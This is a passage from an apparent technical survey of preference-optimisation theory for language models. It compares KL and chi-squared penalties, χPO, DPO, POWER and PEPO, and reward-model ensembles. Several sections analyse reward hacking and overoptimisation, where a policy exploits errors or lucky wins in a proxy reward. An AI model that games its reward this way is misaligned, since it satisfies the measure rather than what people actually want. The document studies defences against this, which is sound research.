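The limit $V$ also caps how much probability training can move to a response that never appeared in the data. In the earlier example with one comparison, a good response beat a fair one and a poor response never appeared. Their reference probabilities were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The χPO loss reaches its minimum once the implicit reward of the good response exceeds that of the fair one by $2R$, which training can achieve by making the fair response extremely rare. The loss does not determine where the freed probability goes. If $V=2R$, the poor response cannot have a higher implicit reward than the good one, so it gets at most $0.10/0.55$, or 18%. With no limit on $V$, it could get almost all the probability,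 as under DPO. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers can control $V$ by clipping, but concede that bounding it properly would mean checking every pair of response probabilities under every policy.

### How far each penalty lets a policy move

When rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the combined penalty the limit is $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

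The A/B/C example shows the effect of this difference. C owed its proxy reward of 5 to two lucky wins, and its true reward was −0.85. Solving for the optimal policy under each penalty gives:

| $\beta$ | Probability of C, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of C, combined | True reward, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.39 | 2% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 47% | −0.09 | 4% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.83 | 8% | 0.49 |
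| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.85 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −0.85 | 39% | 0.18 |

The combined penalty is stricter than KL at any given $\beta$, so it is fairer to compare their best results over all values of $\beta$, which are 0.42 for KL and 0.50 for the combined penalty. Developers who can't measure true reward may care more that the combined penalty tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$. The combined penalty still overoptimises eventually, and it does worse than the lower confidence limits, which gave 0.61. Those limits use the record of each response, whereas a divergence penalty uses only how rare the response is under the reference policy.

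Huang and colleagues show that the two penalties lead to different rates, using the earlier example with a safe response and two rare ones, X and Y. The safe response appears half the time, and when neither X nor Y is in the data, the fitted reward function may wrongly favour Y. If it does, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, the KL-penalised policy gives Y almost every time. Under the combined penalty, the probability of Y grows by a factor of only about 16, so the policy gives Y 0.8% of the time and the safe response 99.2%. Its reward is 0.004 lower than the safe response's.

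In general, χPO's error in this construction is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the version with a second prompt, DPO's and RPO's errors are both at least of order $1/\log n$ for every choice of $\beta$. Reducing $1/\sqrt n$ tenfold takes 100 times as many comparisons, whereas reducing $1/\log n$ tenfold means going from 1,000 comparisons to $10^{30}$.

The same example reproduces DPO's known fault of lowering the probability of winning responses. When $\beta$ is small, the DPO policy gives every response in the data a lower probability than the reference policy does, because the rest of the probability goes to Y. χPO raises the probability of the safe response.

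### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation dataset. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on example summaries and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the win rates, with standard errors over three random seeds.

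| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO performed similarly at DPO's usual setting of $\beta=0.05$ and one epoch. DPO got worse with more training or a weaker penalty, and its summaries had a win rate near zero at $\beta=0.005$ after four epochs. In a two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, while χPO improved and then levelled off. The χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence.

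These results support the claim that χPO is less sensitive to its settings. They don't show that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO, since each method's best result is about 56%. The experiment also departs from the theory. For a whole summary the ratio $z$ can be enormous, which made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues tried replacing $z$ in the link function with $z^{1/4}$ and giving the logarithm a smaller weight. They chose between the options with a small grid search, and report no similar search for DPO. Only one of the six χPO settings in the table, two epochs at $\beta=0.05$, uses the link $z+\log z$, and all three runs at $\beta=0.005$ use the softened form. Huang and colleagues say that this form also has a guarantee under single-policy coverage, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

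### Heavy-tailed errors

KL is also too weak when the proxy reward's error, its difference from the true reward, is occasionally huge. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

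The construction gives responses that score above a threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$ and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\hat r>t)}$. When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.

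Suppose, for example, that the reference policy's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Consider a policy that behaves exactly like the reference policy, except that once in 10,000 attempts it gives a response with a proxy reward above a million. Its average proxy reward is at least 100 points higher, for a KL divergence of about 0.003. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero, so in that limit the whole gain in proxy reward is error.

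Kwa and colleagues leave open whether a different penalty would prevent this. The chi-squared divergence does in many cases, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\hat r)}\,\sqrt{C^\pi-1}.$$

In the example, the policy's coverage coefficient is about $10^{10}$, so even a weak chi-squared penalty would outweigh the gain. The inequality gives no finite bound if the variance is infinite, as it would be if scores exceeded $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$. Both penalties would then be almost zero for the same construction.

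The KL penalty works better when errors are light-tailed. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues show why independence is essential with an example in which the true reward is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an error with standard deviation 2 occurs only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but almost all the highest-scoring responses have a large error. They say the average true reward of these responses approaches 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, but either way the average does not grow without limit.

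"Catastrophic Goodhart" also examines the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An adversarial search found high-scoring strings, but they were very improbable. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

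Light tails would protect these models from the unlimited proxy gains at negligible KL divergence, but not from ordinary overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured falling gold scores with similar systems, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those systems depended on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that bad low-KL policies exist. Training may not find them, and a bounded reward rules them out.

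### When closeness to the reference is part of the goal

Another line of theory treats the KL penalty much more favourably. It judges a policy by the true reward minus the penalty,

$$F(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $\beta$ fixed in advance. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $F$ can grow like $1/\varepsilon$. The usual rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

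The reason is that $F$ is curved around its maximum. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the policy that maximises $F$, the algebra behind the closed-form solution gives $F(\pi^*_\beta)-F(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. When $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for a proxy reward with a small error $e$, this becomes

$$F(\pi^*_\beta)-F(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*_\beta}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

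The loss depends on the square of the error. Since the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

The 2024 result assumes that the reference policy covers a broad range of policies. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) reaches the same rate under single-policy coverage, with an algorithm that adds pessimism about the reward to the KL penalty. So KL does not replace pessimism, even when it is part of the goal. A matching lower bound shows that for small $\varepsilon$ every algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to $C^{\pi^*_\beta}/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so coverage of the optimal policy is necessary as well as sufficient. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the $1/\varepsilon$ rate to the KL divergence in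 the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also studies single-policy coverage, for problems with finitely many actions.

These fast rates are consistent with Huang and colleagues' slow one because they bound different quantities. Suppose a developer cares about $J$ and uses the KL penalty only to help maximize it. The policy $\pi^*_\beta$ can fall short of a comparator $\pi$ by as much as $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so guaranteeing a small shortfall requires a small $\beta$. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*_\beta$ can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, and the number of samples needed grows with that coefficient.

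When the comparator is the safe response, its KL divergence is $\log 2$, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ means setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\log 2$, and the limit on the coverage coefficient becomes $2^{1/\varepsilon}$. That is about 1,000 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, a million for 0.05 and $10^{30}$ for 0.01. If the number of samples grows like $2^{1/\varepsilon}$, the error falls like $1/\log n$. This is the rate in the construction with X and Y, where a small $\beta$ makes the optimal KL-penalised policy favour X, even though X and Y can't be distinguished from the data. χPO only has to match the safe response, which the data cover well.

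The fast rates therefore matter most to developers who use a moderate $\beta$ and want to stay near the reference policy for its own sake, for instance to preserve its style or its other abilities. They give little information about how much true reward a weakly penalised policy will earn.

### Preferences that no reward explains

All these guarantees assume that each response has a reward and that people tend to prefer the response with the higher one. Real preferences can be circular: people may usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can describe this pattern, so theorists instead seek a minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough for any algorithm to guarantee finding such a policy.

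A slightly simplified version of their proof has four responses, P, Q, S and T. The reference policy gives P and Q half the time each, so the data contain only those two. Every pair that excludes T is a tie. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in how T fares:

| Opponent of T | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | tie | T always wins |
| Q | T always wins | tie |
| S | T always loses | T always wins |

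In world 1, P never loses to anything and is a minimax winner. In world 2 the same holds for Q. Each has a coverage coefficient of only 2, but the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many comparisons it has. In world 2, a policy that mostly gives P or S loses to T. In world 1, a policy that mostly gives Q loses to T, and one that mostly gives T loses to S. Mixing the four does not help enough. Huang and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which here is twice the difference between the best opponent's chance of winning and its chance of losing. They show that for every algorithm and every $n$, the expected gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the two worlds.

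These worlds could not exist under the Bradley–Terry model, because a tie between P and Q would mean that they have equal rewards, so T would have the same chance of beating each. A pessimistic policy could also ignore T safely, because the reward of P does not depend on what else people might compare it with, whereas with general preferences T can damage a policy that never uses it.

Some coverage of opponents is therefore necessary. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that first fits a model of the preferences. In each round, it uses a response's predicted margin against the current policy as the reward and updates the policy under the combined penalty. The final policy is an average over the rounds. The guarantee requires every policy that training might produce to have a nearly best opponent close to the reference policy in chi-squared divergence. This condition is stronger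 than covering the minimax winner but weaker than covering every policy, and it fails in the example because the data never include T.

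## Preference data that came from other models

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in every comparison, but developers often train on responses from other models. For UltraFeedback, a common example, a varied pool of models, including GPT-4, wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The usual version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that developers who train a small model on such data cannot look up the probabilities that proprietary models gave to the responses.

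### Two mismatches

Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution that produced the compared responses. It can differ from the trained policy, as in all offline learning. It can also differ from the starting model, in which case $\pi_{\text{data}}$ replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the coverage coefficient $C^\pi$.

A policy close to the starting model in chi-squared divergence has a small coefficient if the starting model wrote the responses in the preference data. If other models wrote them, even the starting model may have a very large coefficient, so pessimistic training no longer guarantees a policy about as good as the starting model.

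Barla and colleagues show the effect on χPO in a simulation with three responses. The best response makes up 93% of the data, so a policy that always gives it has a coefficient of about 1.1. χPO did better than DPO when the starting model had the same distribution as the data. They then used a starting model that gave the best response with probability 0.00025 and almost always gave a worse one. The best policy's coefficient is 4,000 when measured against that model, so χPO treated the response with the most data as highly uncertain and chose a worse one.

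### A poor response that wins by chance

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study how chance errors in the labels interact with these mismatches. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poor response with few comparisons wins by luck, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons loses by luck, and training lowers its probability, which the starting model had right.

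They prove that both can happen with only three responses, here called U, V and W. Each of $n$ comparisons is between U and V with probability $1-1/n$, and between U and W with probability $1/n$. The chance that W appears exactly once is $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is at least $1/e$, or 37%. The true rewards of U and W differ by 1, so the worse of the two wins their comparison 27% of the time. The data are therefore misleading about W with probability at least

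$$\frac1e\cdot\frac1{1+e}\approx0.099,$$

however large $n$ is. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so no response can be more than $e$ times as likely as another.

For the Type I result, U has a true reward of 1 and W has a true reward of 0. Suppose V also has a true reward of 1 and the starting model is already the best policy in the class, giving U and V 42% each and W 16%. Rashidinejad and Tian give the algorithm the correct $\theta$ for U and V, so it only has to learn the one for W. The only evidence about W is one comparison, which it won by chance. DPO's loss falls as W becomes more likely, so for every $\beta>0$ training raises W's probability as far as the class allows. The trained policy gives all three responses equally often, and its true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67, although its KL divergence from the starting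 model is only about 0.1.

SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy, also fails on this example, as does χPO when $\beta\le1/3$. In a second version, V is worth 0 and the starting model gives all three responses with equal probability. DPO, SimPO and IPO, which uses squared error to fit the difference in log-ratios to a fixed target, all fail there. The proposition states that DPO, IPO, SimPO and, for $\beta\le1/3$, χPO each have a suboptimality gap above 0.15 on at least one of these examples, with probability at least 0.099.

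The result doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't apply to these data. If the starting model of the first version had written the responses, about 26% of the pairs would have compared W with U or V, and one lucky win would have made little difference. The example is also more realistic in one way than the earlier one with X and Y, where the policy favoured a response that never appeared in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian point out that gradient training would not change the parameter of such a response.

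### A good response that loses by chance

For the Type II result, U and V have a true reward of 0 and W has a true reward of 1. The starting model is again the best policy in the policy class, and it produces W 58% of the time. W loses its only comparison, so training makes it as unlikely as the class allows, and the model's average true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

This proposition covers DPO, SimPO and RPO at all settings, and χPO and IPO when their regularisation parameters are at most 1. The stated gap is above 0.1, again with probability at least 0.099. The bound on the gap is as low as 0.1 because IPO may lower W only part of the way, whereas the other methods lose 0.24.

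RPO's imitation term makes this failure worse. Nearly all the winning responses are U or V, so imitating them lowers the probability of W whether or not W wins its comparison.

Pessimism about the reward does not help either, because the data hardly cover the starting model. Its coverage coefficient is about $0.66n$, or roughly 660 for 1,000 comparisons, so a guarantee of nearly matching well-covered policies does not apply to it. The only evidence in W's favour is that the starting model preferred it, so whether to keep W depends on how much developers trust that model where there are few comparisons.

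### An adversarial reward with weighted entropy

To deal with lucky wins, Rashidinejad and Tian keep the adversarial reward that RPO uses but remove the KL penalty. In its place they use weighted entropy, which Silviu Guiaşu introduced in 1971. For one prompt it is

$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

where $w(y)$ is a positive weight for each response. The objective is then

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\big[V_r(\pi)+\beta H_w(\pi)\big]+\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

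Here $V_r(\pi)$ is again the policy's lead over a baseline, and $\ell(r)$ is the misfit to the comparisons. The entropy term favours policies that spread their probability, and it does not depend on the starting model. The policy can therefore move far from that model when the comparisons support it, whereas a KL penalty discourages such moves.

As in RPO, the maximum and minimum can trade places under a convexity condition on the reward class. For a fixed reward, the best policy satisfies

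$$r(y)=\beta w(y)\big[\log\pi(y)+1\big]+\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for every response and cancels in a comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian set $w(y)=1/|y|$, the inverse of the response's length in tokens, and use the winning responses as the baseline. With $m_\theta(y)=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+1\big)/|y|$, the loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[m_\theta(y_{w,i})-m_\theta(y_{l,i})\big]\Big)-\frac{\eta\beta}{n}\sum_i\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{|y_{w,i}|}.$$

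The method is called POWER. The first sum in its objective compares the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, with a small correction for length. The second sum trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

The derivation has a gap when the weights differ, because it drops the policy's average of $w(y)$ as a constant even though that average changes with the policy. The omission probably matters little in practice for responses of hundreds of tokens, where $1/|y|$ is tiny.

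The guarantee for the original maximin policy, up to constant factors, is

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big[\big(\mathcal C(\pi)^2+1\big)(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+\log\big(T|\mathcal V|\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the length of the longest response, $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in RPO's bound. The last term replaces the KL divergence between the comparator and the starting model, which can be arbitrarily large. With 128,000 possible tokens and responses of up to 1,000 tokens it is about 19, whereas ordinary entropy could reach nearly 12,000. But for $R=5$ and $\iota=1$ the first term already exceeds 22,000, so the change improves what is usually the smaller part of the bound.

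POWER finds the best policy in the examples with a lucky win once $\eta$ exceeds a small multiple of $1/n$. It succeeds because of the imitation term, since W is so rare among the winners. The same calculation shows that RPO also succeeds in these examples, which is consistent with the first proposition not including it. In the examples with an unlucky loss, POWER still has a gap above 0.2.

### Labels that change during training

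To deal with unlucky losses, Rashidinejad and Tian let the preference labels change as training proceeds. Take a pair that makes up a share $\mu$ of the comparisons, and in which one response won a fraction $p>\tfrac12$ of the time. Let $d$ be that response's $\theta$ minus the other's, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $l$ an adjustable label that starts at 1. In a simplified version of POWER without the imitation term, each step changes $d$ by

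$$\alpha\mu\Big[(2p-1)\,l-\big(\sigma(d)-(1-p)\big)\Big].$$

When $l=1$, the bracket equals $p-\sigma(d)$, so ordinary training moves the predicted win rate $\sigma(d)$ towards the observed one. The bracket is zero when the label equals

$$\bar l=\frac{\sigma(d)-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

After each step, the method moves $l$ a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards $\bar l$. For a rarely compared pair, $\alpha\mu$ is small, so the label reaches $\bar l$ and training stops before the policy has changed much. For a frequently compared pair, the predicted win rate changes faster than the label and approaches the observed win rate. Rashidinejad and Tian prove both statements for a continuous version of these updates.

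Solving the two equations together shows where training ends. If $d_0$ is the starting value of $d$, the final value satisfies

$$d-d_0=\frac{\alpha\mu}{\gamma}\,\big(p-\sigma(d)\big).$$

Suppose the starting model predicts that two responses are equally likely to win, but one of them won 80% of the comparisons. The final predicted win rate for that response is 51% if $\alpha\mu/\gamma$ is 0.1, 71% if it is 10, and 79% if it is 100. The method pulls each preference towards its starting value, most strongly where there are few comparisons. This pull never disappears entirely, although the theorem's error bound for well-covered pairs shrinks to zero with longer training.

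Dynamic labels resemble the label smoothing of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, but they preserve the starting model's preference, including any mistake in it, rather than pulling every pair towards indifference. Developers therefore have to balance $\gamma$, which protects the starting model, against $\eta$, which favours the responses that often win in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian analyse the two parts separately and give no guarantee for POWER-DL, which combines them.

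### Results with existing and freshly sampled responses

The experiments tested the methods on Llama 3 8B with prompts from two datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). For each dataset, one experiment used the existing responses and another used responses sampled from the starting model, with a reward model picking the best and worst of these samples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

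| Prompts and responses | DPO | RPO | χPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 18.5 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, sampled | 40.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 22.5 | 19.1 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, sampled | 44.2 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

On AlpacaEval, POWER-DL's largest gain over DPO is 13.0 points, with existing HelpSteer2 responses, and the other three gains are 4.5 to 6.3 points. Dynamic labels account for 2 to 4 points of these gains. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the largest gain is 11.5 points, also with existing HelpSteer2 responses, and the others are 3.1 to 5.2 points. POWER-DL leads every method tested on the length-controlled measure, but χPO beats it by a point on Arena-Hard with sampled HelpSteer2 responses.

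χPO roughly matches DPO when the starting model wrote the responses, and falls 7 to 9 points behind when other models did. This is what the theory predicts if closeness to the starting model stops indicating coverage. But the experiments with existing responses also used much weaker starting models, with win rates of 5% to 8% against 33% for the others, so staying close to the starting model was costlier for that reason too.

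Length normalisation may explain part of POWER's advantage. SimPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, but it has neither the imitation term nor dynamic labels. With existing HelpSteer2 responses, SimPO beat DPO by 6.8 points, and POWER-DL beat SimPO by 6.2.

### An ensemble of policies

Barla and colleagues estimate uncertainty from disagreement between policies. Their method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy $\pi^\ell$ on each. The members share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so an ensemble needs little more memory than a single model. The final policy is

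$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi^\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^\ell(x)}.$$

The offset $\zeta^\ell(x)$ puts the members' scores for a prompt on a common scale. Each member's offset is its average log-ratio to the starting model, calculated on responses from the other subsets. A response gets a high probability only if every member scores it highly. Ensembles of reward models apply the same idea to a separately trained reward, whereas PEPO needs no reward model.

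The theory also needs a second source of pessimism. PEPO shifts the argument of the sigmoid in each member's loss, so that $k$ wins in $m$ comparisons count as a win rate of $k/(m+2)$. In the A/B/C example, suppose that two members are each trained on one of C's two wins over B. Without the shift, both estimate that C always beats B, and taking the minimum changes nothing. With the shift, both estimate that C wins a third of the time, which puts C's reward at −0.69, below the 0.72 for A, which won 35 of 50 comparisons in each subset.

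For any pair, the chance that all $L$ members overestimate the win rate is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. Making this hold for every prompt and pair at once requires

$$L\;\ge\;\tfrac72\log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses. More members than necessary are harmful, because each then has less data.

The guarantee concerns $F$, the true reward minus the KL penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap in $F$ between any comparator $\pi$ and the final policy is at most of order

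$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,C^\pi\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. A second bound shrinks like $1/(\beta n)$ but depends on the largest ratio between the comparator's and the data's probabilities. The coefficient $C^\pi$ uses the data's true distribution, which PEPO never has to know.

This theorem applies only when there are finitely many prompts and responses and each has its own parameters. The formula requires 19 members for one prompt with three responses and $\delta=0.05$, but more than 80,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, where the factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ also makes the bound meaningless. The language-model experiments used two to four members and a small constant shift, so they relied mainly on disagreement between members.

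The minimum protects against lucky wins but not unlucky losses. If only one member was trained on a lucky win, the other members' lower estimates keep the response's probability down. But one member trained on an unlucky loss is enough to lower that probability, because the minimum uses its low estimate and ignores the others.

### Sampling from the minimum

Rejection sampling avoids the need to calculate PEPO's normalising constant. Leaving out the offsets, the method draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability under the member that produced it. Otherwise it draws again. The overall chance of acceptance is

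$$Z(x)=\sum_y\min_\ell\pi^\ell(y\mid x),$$

which is 1 if the members agree completely and 0 if they share no response. Getting a response with probability $1-\delta$ takes at most about $\log(1/\delta)/Z(x)$ draws.

Small disagreements over individual tokens add up over a long response. Barla and colleagues found that acceptance fell towards zero as the members trained longer. Sampling often reached its limit of about 16 attempts, and an AlpacaEval run took about 80 hours on an A100 processor. They suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" when the attempts run out.

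For most experiments, they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum over members separately for each next token and then rescales. This cut the evaluation to about 1.25 hours. They argue that the guarantee carries over, but their proof treats rescaling at every token as equivalent to rescaling once over whole responses. The two differ when the members disagree more after some partial responses than after others.

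### Results from 7 to 34 billion parameters

Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and used Llama 3 70B to compare their answers with the starting model's. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not give its best version. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when it used three ensemble members for Llama 3.1 8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr and Mistral models. They report that PEPO also improved on DPO with Yi-34B.

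| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The table shows each method at its best epoch. PEPO's leads over χPO are about two and a half standard errors. Those errors don't include variation between training runs, because every run used the same random seed. The last column understates RPO's performance, because the version tested was trained to imitate losing responses as well as winning ones.

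It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from pessimism. One variant of rejection sampling replaces the minimum with the members' average probability minus 0.1 standard deviations, whereas the theory would require subtracting $\sqrt{L-1}$ standard deviations, or 1.4 for three members. This variant is close to a plain average, yet it had the highest win rate in the comparison of sampling methods on Llama. Combining several models may therefore help for reasons unrelated to pessimism.

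### What each method must know about the data

| Method | Required knowledge of the data's origin | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | The starting model wrote the responses | General policy classes |
| RPO | Samples from a baseline that the data cover | Convex reward classes |
| POWER | Samples from a baseline that the data cover | Convex reward classes, with equal weights |
| PEPO | None | Finite prompts and responses |

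RPO and POWER need only samples from their baseline, which the winning responses supply, and POWER doesn't need the starting model's probabilities. Barla and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they group RPO with χPO as methods that need to know the data's distribution, and call PEPO the first method of its kind that does not. No method in the table both avoids assumptions about the data's origin, as PEPO does, and has a guarantee for general policy classes, which Barla and colleagues call the most important open question.

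Another option is to calculate uncertainty from the comparisons themselves. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network, with links weighted by how often people compared them. They reduce each response's reward by a penalty that is larger when its links to the others are weaker. The penalty requires no knowledge of who wrote the responses, but it is useful only when a prompt has several compared pairs, because with a single pair both responses get the same penalty, which cancels.

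## Subtracting a penalty for reward uncertainty

The simplest argument for pessimism needs an uncertainty penalty $\Gamma(x,y)$ at least as large as the proxy reward's error. For three responses with known win counts, a confidence limit provides this penalty. No such formula exists for a reward model with billions of parameters, and most of the responses it scores during policy training have never appeared in a comparison. Developers therefore estimate the uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models or from the internal features of a single one. They subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward model's score and train the policy on the result.

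### From disagreement to a lower score

An ensemble is a set of reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$ trained for the same task. The models fit the comparisons about equally well, but their training differs in random details, such as the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. The comparisons constrain the models less on unfamiliar responses, so their scores can differ more there. The spread of the scores is used as the estimate of uncertainty.

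Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

The mean is not pessimistic. It dilutes one member's overestimate, but a large enough error still raises it. The minimum does not overestimate a response's reward as long as at least one member does not. If each of five members independently overestimated the reward half the time, all five would overestimate it only about 3% of the time. In the variance rule, the parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

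Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a suspect response 1 and the other two score it −1, while all ten score a safe response 0.5. A policy trained on the mean would favour the suspect response, which has a mean of 0.6. Scoring by the minimum, or by the mean minus half the variance, would favour the safe response, which scores 0.5 under both rules. The suspect response has a minimum of −1 and a variance of 0.64, so it scores −1 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second.

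Variance is measured in squared units of reward, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. If every reward doubles, $\lambda$ has to halve to keep the same ranking. Some developers instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which has the same units as the reward. With a multiple of 1, the suspect response gets −0.2.

All these rules except the mean need a further step, because comparisons do not determine the constant added to all of a member's scores for a prompt. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 10 and 11. Both minimums come from the first member, so the first response ranks higher. If the second member's scores were −10 and −9, both minimums would come from that member and the second response would rank higher, although neither member's preferences would have changed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping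 or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

### An adversary who pays to change the odds

The rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score a probability of $1/k$. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

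$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This has the same form as the KL-penalised problem for the policy, and the same algebra solves it. Define

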